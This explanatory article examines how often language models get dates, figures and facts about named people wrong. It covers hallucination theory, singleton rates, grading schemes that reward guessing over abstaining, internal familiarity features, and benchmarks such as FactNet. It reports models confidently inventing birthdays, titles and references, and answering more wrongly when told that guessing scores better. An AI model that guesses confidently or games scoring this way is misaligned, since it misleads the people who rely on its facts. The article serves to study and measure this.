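# Numbers, dates and named people: how often AI models get them wrong, and whether such claims should be checked by default

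## What makes a claim high-risk

Many people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up facts, often small, exact ones like a date of birth, the population of a town or the name of a company's founder. The large language models behind these chatbots usually answer in fluent prose that reads the same whether the detail is right or made up. Some wrong details have led to privacy complaints in Europe, and others to defamation suits.

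AI models may well be especially prone to errors in figures, dates and facts about named people, and software may well need to check such claims by default. But the evidence is easy to misread, partly because researchers define errors and count claims differently.

### One biography, seven claims

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot about Maren Oduvald, an invented scientist, and gets this answer:

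> Maren Oduvald, born on 14 March 1961 in Tromsø, is a hydrologist. She wrote her thesis under Pieter Haakstra and later succeeded him as head of the Norland Ice Survey. She has published 47 papers, and her work has helped engineers forecast spring floods.

A claim is a single statement in an answer that a reader can check as true or false on its own. Its type is the kind of information it contains.

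| Claim | Type |
|---|---|
| Oduvald's date of birth is 14 March 1961 | date |
| Her place of birth is Tromsø | place |
| She is a hydrologist | general statement |
| Pieter Haakstra supervised her thesis | name |
| She succeeded Haakstra as head of the Norland Ice Survey | relation |
| She has published 47 papers | quantity |
| Her work has helped engineers to forecast spring floods | general statement |

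The relation is the least obvious of these labels. If Haakstra had succeeded Oduvald, the sentence would be false even though both names were right. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Lionel Messi acquired the club PSG, when the club acquired Messi.

Software can split a text into claims. The system in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) turns each sentence of a biography into a record with separate fields for the subject, the time, the place and any wording, such as "reportedly", that marks the claim as uncertain. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that how finely the software splits the text affects the result. If only Oduvald's date of birth is wrong, one claim in seven is false, or 14%. Counting the date and place of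 birth as a single claim makes it one in six, or 17%. A poor splitter may even correct the date while rewriting the sentence, which gives the answer a higher score than it deserves.

Types also overlap, since a birth date is both a date and a claim about a person. Mishra and colleagues file a wrong birth date for Messi under "entity", along with wrong places. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026), which classifies corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, puts dates under "number error" and misspelt personal names under "word error". A wrong birth date would therefore fall under a different heading in each study, so anyone comparing their results has to check what the headings cover first.

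### From memory and from documents

A model with no search tool relies only on its training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. Nobody labels the sentences in that text true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. After the words "Maren Oduvald, born on", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If Oduvald is a head of state, one date gets nearly all of the probability, but for a little-known hydrologist it may be spread over hundreds of dates, all in the right format. The model picks one anyway, and the reader can't tell from the text how widely the probability was spread.

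For well-documented subjects, a wrong date now more often comes from a model failing to recall a fact it has stored than from a gap in its training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it supply what was missing. To find out whether it could recall the fact, they asked for it without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when answering directly. When the models could work through intermediate steps first, the failures fell to 11–12%.

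Models did worst on rare facts. Of the facts it had stored, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 85% of those from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 63% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Even the obscure facts in this test came from Wikipedia, so the results probably overstate how well models recall facts about private individuals, who have little written about them.

The three models tested in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gave the right gender and age for more than 97% of the public figures whose names they recognised. So a claim is not unreliable merely because it is about a person. The amount of text that exists about that person seems to matter more.

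The awkward cases are names that a model recognises but has little information about. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computation inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it declined to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activated a signal that switched off this refusal, while an unfamiliar one, "Michael Batkin", did not, so the model declined. But the signal could also activate when the model recognised a name and had stored nothing else about the person, and the model then invented an answer. This might happen with a hydrologist whose name appears in a few reference lists.

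With retrieval, the system fetches documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model to answer from. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that this has made answers more accurate, though not completely so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that their statistical account of such errors also applies to models with search. Retrieval also allows a different kind of mistake, in which the answer links to a real source that supports only part of the claim. A search for Oduvald might bring up a staff page that gives her year of birth as 1961 but no day or month. If the answer still reads "14 March 1961" and links to that page, the page supports the year, but the day and month came from somewhere else.

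### What counts as wrong

These errors are usually called hallucinations, but researchers disagree on what the word covers. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include fluent text that external evidence does not support, which would cover Oduvald's 14 March even if that date happened to be right. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors, because a reader who sees "I am not sure, but maybe 1961" has been warned. Only 35% of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

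The broad meaning of "hallucination" is more practical for comparing types of claim: a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Whether the model expressed doubt can then be recorded separately. A model can express doubt by hedging or by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

The error rate for a type of claim is the number of wrong claims of that type divided by the total, which may or may not include abstentions. OpenAI's article compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

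| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 54% | 76% |
| questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, divides it by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, and publishes the result as a "hallucination rate" for its own test, AA-Omniscience. Neither figure measures how often a model is wrong when it answers, which for the newer model was more than half the time.

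Calibration is a separate property, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives ten birth dates with 10% confidence in each, and gets one right, is well calibrated but nearly useless as a source of birth dates. It need not mislead anyone, as long as its answers include the 10% figure.

### Four questions that people run together

We can't judge how much an error matters from how often models make it. Suppose Oduvald has published 44 papers, not the 47 given in the answer. Models may well get publication counts wrong quite often, but this mistake harms almost nobody. Now suppose the answer had also included a false claim that she lost her post for falsifying flood data. Models might invent such claims very rarely, but a single one could end a career.

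Risk may also depend on whether the answer shows doubt. Kim and colleagues regard confident errors as more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check. Software may not make up for the missing cue. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detection methods flagged confident errors less often than openly uncertain answers, where the reader already has a warning.

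Finally, whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. A model may guess 14 March and be right by luck, or it may faithfully reproduce a web page that is wrong. A test of short questions, which compares each answer with a known correct one, measures whether the answers are true but not whether a source supports them.

### Shares, rates and vague answers

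Numbers can make up most of the errors without being more likely to be wrong than other claims. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are numeric, and six of those are wrong, along with four of the other 40. Numbers then make up 60% of the errors, but the error rate is 10% for both groups. If the same ten errors came from 80 numeric claims and 20 others, numbers would still make up 60% of the errors, but their error rate would be 7.5%, against 20% for the rest.

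Published results often report the share of errors that were of a given type. Mishra and colleagues found that entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors in answers from 2023 versions of ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. Iwamoto and colleagues studied 234 corrections to human-written text in a business newspaper, and 79 were number errors. Calculating an error rate from either figure would also require counting the entities or numbers that were right, and a business newspaper prints many numbers. Some datasets cannot show frequency at all. Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) built *HalluVerse25* by having GPT-4 insert errors of randomly chosen types into true sentences from biographies, so the mix of types reflects their procedure and not what models do unprompted.

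Precise claims are also riskier because they are easier to prove wrong than vague ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If Oduvald's real date of birth were 15 March 1962, "14 March 1961" would be false and "the early 1960s" would be true, even though the vaguer answer may not reflect better knowledge. It is hard to imagine what would refute the claim that her work has helped engineers. Part of any measured gap in error rates between dates and general statements may therefore exist because errors in dates are easier to catch.

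Graders have to decide how to treat coarse answers. Calderon and colleagues separately labeled answers that were correct at a different level of detail and excluded them from the score. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) treats many failures as failures of specificity and proposes wording each claim as precisely as the evidence allows. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses training for a similar purpose, so that a model can give something between a full answer and a refusal. A weak system could look trustworthy just by being vague. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* acknowledges this and recommends reporting both how much detail remains and how much of it is supported.

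### The newsroom precedent

Magazines faced a version of this problem with human writers. Fabry's *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (2017) recounts that *Time* hired Nancy Ford as a secretarial assistant in 1923, and that her job soon grew to include verifying basic dates, names and facts in finished articles. In an August 1927 memo, Briton Hadden, one of the magazine's founders, described how a checker put a dot over each word, using color to record what kind of support it had. Red meant she had confirmed the word in an authoritative source, such as a reference book, and black meant she had confirmed it in a newspaper. Green meant she could not check the word or had accepted it on the author's authority.

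Some magazines still verify names and dates. CJR's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017) describes this as the checkers' "bread-and-butter work".

Newsrooms also seem to consider how often an error occurs separately from how much it matters. In a guide for GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the news researcher Mariam Elba ranks statements by how much scrutiny they would draw if they proved wrong. She puts disparaging statements about a person or organisation at the top, with statistics and then dates some way below. A separate list covers the errors that checkers find most often, which occur when journalists write from memory. These involve names and titles, superlatives, dates and places, figures, and quotations. Elba recommends noting a source for each statement of fact while drafting. A model that writes from memory keeps no such notes,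 so anyone who checks its answer has to find the sources from scratch.

Checking every claim is slow, and even professionals prioritize. Borel's *Fact-checking 101*, a tip sheet for journalists, begins by telling them to check everything. If their budget is tight, it tells them to put potential legal liabilities and tricky technical explanations first, and to include facts that are easy to look up but also easy to get wrong.

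## A researcher's birthday: why models guess isolated facts

In May 2025, the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, named the right university but gave the wrong title and year (2002). DeepSeek's R1 gave a plausible but false title, "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout placed it at MIT in 2007.

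A handful of questions about one man can't show how often models do this. But a mathematical theory predicts errors on this kind of fact and, under certain conditions, gives a minimum rate for them.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The theory starts from the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is that one Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. No rule leads to that fact, so if the training text doesn't contain it, a model can't infer it from the rest of the text.

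Birthdays are arbitrary in the same way, so storing a million of them doesn't help a model work out another person's.

The theory assumes that the training text contains no false statements, to show that models would still make errors. Real training text contains many false statements, and models repeat some of them, so real error rates may well be higher.

It also concerns only pretraining, the first stage of training, which produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training.

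### Why telling true from false matters

Kalai and colleagues connect the errors that a base model generates to an easier task, which is sorting true statements from false ones.

Take every plausible statement of the form "this person's birthday is that date". Put the valid ones in a set V, along with honest answers of "I don't know", and the false ones in a set E. Now build a test in which half of the statements come from the training text, and so are valid, and the other half come at random from E. A base model can sort them, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and to reject it otherwise. For any base model, the following then holds:

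**err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

- **err** is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on the sorting test (the letters stand for "is it valid").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, against one right date and "I don't know", so this is about 0.5%.
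- **δ** is a calibration error. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all the statements it would accept with the total probability of those same statements in the training text.

The short proof covers two ways that sorting can go wrong. In the first, the model accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test.

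In the second case, the model rejects true statements because it gives them too little probability. If δ is small, the model still gives the rejected group as a whole about as much probability as the training text does. Each true statement in the group gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true statements can't account for much of the total, and the rest must be on false ones.

So if a model missorted 10% of the birthday statements, at least 19.5% minus δ of the birthdays it generated would be wrong. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted group too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its training score, so training would not normally settle there.

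### Counting the facts that appear once

Nobody can easily measure err_iiv for all the birthdays in the world, but for arbitrary facts we can count a stand-in, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 moths, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. By Turing's estimate, the next moth has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the collection. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Kalai and Vempala applied it to facts, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and the answer "I don't know". They call the share of training facts that appear exactly once the singleton rate.

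If the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. A base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong if the questions come from the same mix of people as the training text.

Those 200 people matter because they indicate how many similar people the training text has left out altogether. The model could memorise all 200 dates, but it has to guess the birthdays of the people left out.

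The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has some corrections:

**err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4, far more than the singleton rate, so the bound guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an illustration. At the same singleton rate, the minimum is about 8% minus δ with a million examples and about 19% minus δ with a billion.

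Kalai and colleagues also show that some training method gives a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate. In this idealised setting, then, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the singleton rate.

Kalai and Vempala doubt that bigger training sets would make singletons disappear, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the dataset gets. Developers also delete duplicate pages, so a fact that appears several times on the web could appear only once in the training data.

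### What the theory predicts for each type of claim

The table applies the theory to examples from both papers.

| Claim | Does a pattern predict it? | How often does it appear in training text? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of a country | no | very often | few errors |
| Einstein's birthday | no | often | few errors |
| A birthday printed in a single obituary | no | once | many errors on facts of this kind |
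| An unremarkable detail in the minutes of a town meeting | no | once | many errors on facts of this kind |
| 572 is less than 120,523 | yes | irrelevant | no statistical reason for errors |
| The title of a published article | no | usually several times | no statistical reason for errors |

A claim is therefore not risky just because it contains a number. Three of these claims involve dates or numbers, and only the obituary is a problem. The theory also doesn't imply that dates are riskier than names. The name of Maren Oduvald's thesis supervisor and the number of papers she has written are as arbitrary as her date of birth. If each appears on one web page, the theory applies equally to all of them.

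The number of possible wrong answers matters. For a question with only two possible answers, the term 2/min|E_c| equals 2, which makes the bound useless, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. A guess at an exact date will almost always be wrong. This is a statistical reason to worry more about exact claims when they are also obscure.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Researchers usually want their work noticed, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Yet invented references are among the best-known chatbot errors. The theory allows for this because it gives a minimum error rate, not a maximum. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably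 than a database does. A low singleton rate therefore doesn't show that models will get a type of claim right.

Models can get numbers wrong for a similar reason. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the word has only one. The model made this error because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's R1, which can spell a word out step by step before answering, counted letters reliably.

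### A test with films and invented biographies

Outsiders can't count how often most facts appear in a commercial model's training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by making their own training sets and controlling how often each fact appeared in them.

The researchers started with bigram models, very simple models that pick each item based only on the one before it. The facts were rows from the film database IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 rows and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

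That is half of what one might expect from the singleton rate alone. This doesn't contradict the theory, though, because the theory subtracts miscalibration, which also rose as singletons became more common.

Miao and Kearns then generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They used the biographies to fine-tune four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across the training sets, and the models made up less when that share was lower.

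They also tried to reduce the errors by deliberately making the models less calibrated. In one run with the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about someone's birthday, stayed about the same.

The 40% figure needs some care, though. In the GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end made things worse, and repeating them at the start helped by only 8–10%. The measure also covers statements that a model generates without being asked a question. Miao and Kearns think the repetition steers a model towards facts it has learned well. A user who asks about Oduvald has already chosen the subject, so a tendency to talk about better-known people wouldn't help.

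The study is an encouraging but narrow test of the theory. The models were small and old, the biographies followed templates, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal. The experiments varied how often facts appeared but not the type of fact, so they support the idea that rarity causes errors but don't show whether models get birth dates wrong more often than equally rare facts about employers.

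### Ways around the bound

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* shows that errors are unavoidable for a calibrated base model facing enough rare facts. A finished product can avoid them. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The result doesn't apply to this system because it is badly calibrated. It says "I don't know" nearly all the time, an answer that seldom appears in the training text.

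Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to Kalai and Vempala's original model and attribute its unavoidable errors to a property they call innovation, the probability that a language model produces statements that were not in its training data. A model that innovates will very probably also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and adding training data can't by itself remove the problem.

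The result depends on the strong assumption that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. This seems reasonable for birthdays, but it is clearly wrong for sums and anything else a model can work out from what it has learned. For arbitrary facts, the practical lesson of both papers is roughly that a model should either repeat what it has stored or decline to answer.

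A model with search can read a birthday from the right web page instead of recalling it, but only if someone has put the birthday online. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy can never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or search ability, because some questions have no answer that it could find. On those questions, it matters whether the model abstains or guesses.

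### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach models to abstain, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare their models encourage guessing.

On most tests a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so it earns about 0.003 points on average. That is more than the zero for abstaining, so over thousands of such questions a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

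They propose instead to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1−t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for this case.) If a model answers with probability p of being right, its expected score is p − 3(1−p), which is above zero only if p is more than 75%.

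| Response | Average score, ordinary grading | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess at a birthday | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| Answer with a 60% chance of being right | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Answer with an 80% chance of being right | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance could still score below a fair answer with invented facts.

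An experiment in the *Nature* paper shows how ordinary grading encourages guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. Kalai and colleagues then told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should guess if unsure. With that instruction, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, but the model's score still rose on the usual measure, the share of questions answered correctly.

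Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy: having the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagree. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But when scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

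All this is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that the tests cause chatbots to guess, because nobody has shown how closely companies' training follows the tests. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

### Familiar names inside the model

A model needs some internal sign of what it has stored in order to abstain at the right times. Researchers have found such signs, but they seem to track whether a name is familiar more than whether the model has stored the particular fact.

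Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that separate known from unknown subjects in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features active almost exclusively for one group. They found features for both groups. One of the features for known subjects responded to "Yellow Submarine" as a Beatles song, and one of those for unknown subjects responded to "Turquoise Submarine".

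The researchers then changed the strength of these features. In the smallest Gemma model, turning up the "unknown" feature made the chatbot refuse nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training teaches a chatbot to use a signal that is already there.

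In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found something similar in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, by adjusting a familiarity signal at a single layer. Adjusting it in one direction raised refusals on well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and adjusting it in the other lowered refusals on unknown subjects from 73% to zero. Familiarity is therefore separate from the decision to abstain, and a developer could in principle change that decision without teaching the model any new facts.

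A model's size seems to affect the accuracy of its answers more than its internal signal of how well known a person is. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish models on the names of real athletes. Even in the smallest model, internal activity separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly. Larger models were better at answering questions about the athletes correctly.

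Recognition can also be measured from models' answers. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) scores a person by the share of 36 leading models that can give at least one specific, correct fact about them beyond what the question contains. A score of 0.12 means about four models did so. The rest either declined or made something up, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

However, one correct fact is weak evidence. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives a real example of the misfire described earlier, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a name and invents the rest. When researchers asked for a paper by their colleague Josh Batson, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write.

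When the researchers suppressed the features for familiar names strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. They caution that such experiments need unusually strong interventions, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

Adam Kalai may be a similar case. His name is on many research papers, so a model could easily recognise it, but probably few pages give his birthday. This explanation is a guess, because nobody examined the internal workings of DeepSeek-V3 when it produced its three dates.

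## Error rates by type of fact: the FactNet test and other measurements

The most direct comparison of error rates by type of fact comes from *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, an open database that supplies some of the fact boxes on Wikipedia, and linked them where possible to passages in Wikipedia articles. They drew 2,000 facts, 500 of each of four types, and turned each into a short question such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" They asked two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, to answer from memory.

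An answer counted as correct if it matched the value in Wikidata, after software allowed for different date formats, units and alternative names. The results by type cover only GPT-4o, and only the facts that the researchers label English.

| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations between people and organisations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
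| Measured quantities | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Locations | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

These percentages count refusals in the total, but GPT-4o rarely refused, so excluding refusals raises the error rate for dates only from 34.2% to 35.0%.

GPT-4o got dates wrong about twice as often as measured quantities, and it got relations, whose answers are usually names, wrong nearly as often as dates. These figures don't support a general warning about numbers. The test included no general statements such as "she is a hydrologist", so it can't show whether any of the four types is riskier than those.

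Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. In 34% of them the model confused one person or thing with another, often one with a similar name. In 28% it gave the wrong one of several dates, such as a date of death instead of a date of birth. Another 24% had the right unit but the wrong number. Only 14% were inventions with no clear source.

If this breakdown covers the same questions as the table, dates account for about 36% of the errors and swapped dates for 28%, so most of the wrong dates were real dates that belonged to another event. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, by contrast, were made up. Swapped dates may be harder to catch than invented ones, because a reader who glances at the person's Wikipedia page will find the date there.

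### How firm the percentages are

The table covers far fewer than 500 facts per type, because Shen and colleagues also split the 2,000 facts across three tiers of languages, from those with the most material on Wikipedia to those with the least, and the table includes only the first tier. They don't give the number of facts in each tier, but GPT-4o's overall error rate of 34.1% is the plain average of its rates in the three tiers (22.4%, 35.7% and 44.1%), which suggests that the tiers were about equal in size. If so, the first tier had about 167 facts of each type.

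With 167 facts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for dates and for relations, and between 5 and 6 points for quantities and locations. These margins are too wide to establish whether the error rate is higher for dates than for relations, or for quantities than for locations. The gap between dates and quantities is 17.7 points, with a margin of about 9, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

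It is a little uncertain whether the 22.4% figure covers only English, because the researchers label it both "English" and "Tier 1" and elsewhere list ten languages in that tier. If English made up only a tenth of the tier, there would be about 17 English facts per type, too few to show anything. The actual number was probably a good deal higher, because the refusal rate for dates was 2.4%, and a single refusal out of 17 would be 6%.

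The totals are also slightly inconsistent. The four error rates in the table average 23.8%, but the reported overall rate is 22.4%. Unequal numbers of facts per type could explain the difference, although the researchers describe the types as equal. The overall figures (22.4% wrong, 74.9% correct and 2.5% refused) sum to 99.8%, which is further from 100% than rounding allows. These discrepancies are much smaller than the gap between dates and quantities, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimals.

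A more serious limitation is the age of the model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and answered almost everything. Some newer models abstain on a large share of short factual questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on about half of SimpleQA. Such a model might decline many of the questions GPT-4o got wrong, and how often it declines might differ between dates and relations.

### Dates in general, or facts about people?

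Wikidata has a code for every kind of fact, such as P569 for a date of birth. In a separate audit, Shen and colleagues looked at facts that their software had failed to find in Wikipedia articles. They used the same four types and listed the codes under each, which stand for the following:

| Type of fact | Kinds of fact in the audit |
|---|---|
| Dates | birth, death, start, end |
| Relations | spouse, father, mother, child |
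| Quantities | elevation, area, height |
| Locations | place of birth, place of death, map coordinates |

If the 2,000 test questions had a similar mix, the two types with high error rates were mostly about people, while the quantity questions were mostly about mountains, lakes and buildings. GPT-4o might then get facts wrong more because they are about people than because they are dates. For example, it might do as badly on a little-known footballer's height as on their birthday.

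Locations complicate this reading, because places of birth and death are also facts about people, yet locations had the lowest error rate. One possible reason is that birthplaces are easier to guess than birthdays. A model that has learned only that someone was a Danish politician will sometimes be right if it answers Copenhagen, but nationality doesn't help narrow down a birthday.

The match between the audit and the test is also only a guess. Relations in the test results cover "people, orgs", so some of the questions were probably about companies or institutions rather than families.

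On questions about family, a strict grader could mark a true answer wrong. If a politician has three children and the Wikidata entry behind the question names only one, a model that correctly names another would not match the stored value. Some of the 31.7% may therefore be true answers.

The subject of a question seems to matter about as much as the type of fact. GPT-4o's error rate rose by 21.7 points between the first and third tiers, almost exactly the gap between locations and dates. The questions were built from English labels, so the rise may be due less to their language than to their subjects, since people and places documented mainly in smaller Wikipedias tend to be less well known.

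The test is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was unreliable on people's dates and relations, and some evidence against treating every number in an answer as suspect.

### Miscalculating and misremembering

Results from real conversations seem at first to be different for numbers. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) selected 400 chats, each with two questions and two answers, from a public collection of a million recorded between April and August 2023. People checked all 800 answers and found faults in 251 of them (31.4%). When the researchers grouped the chats by topic, "Math & Number Problems" and "Dates, Time & Calendar Info" tied for the highest rate, at 60% each.

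But few of these questions seem to have asked the model to recall a fact. The most typical words in the first topic include "prime", "solve", "equation" and "probability", so users were mostly asking for calculations. Those in the second include "today", "yesterday", "current" and "Friday". Many of these users probably wanted to know what day it was, which a model can't determine without a clock or a search tool.

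Ren and colleagues give an example of a faulty calculation. A model was asked the price of a bat, given that the bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. It set up the right equation but simplified it wrongly. Anyone can work out the correct answer, $0.50, from the question alone, which isn't possible for a fact such as the year of Maren Oduvald's birth.

A single error rate for "numbers" would combine errors of calculation with errors of recall, which need different remedies. A calculator or more steps of working can fix a wrong sum, while a wrong birth date calls for a source or an admission of doubt.

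There are other reasons to treat the 60% figures as weak evidence. Of the 400 chats, 46% included the small open model Vicuna-13B and only five included GPT-4. The 24 topics averaged about 33 answers each, so a 60% rate has a margin of error of at least 17 points either way. The definition of a fault was also broad, since 85 of the 251 faults were answers that conflicted with what the user had asked, whether or not they contained a false statement. The checkers agreed with one another only moderately well.

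*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested calculation and memory separately, giving 14 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, more than 10,000 prompts across nine tasks. Some tasks require counting or arithmetic, such as deciding whether 7,411 is prime or how many planets have names beginning with M. Others require memory, such as writing a biography. In one task, the model is told to describe a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, which could not have happened because Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

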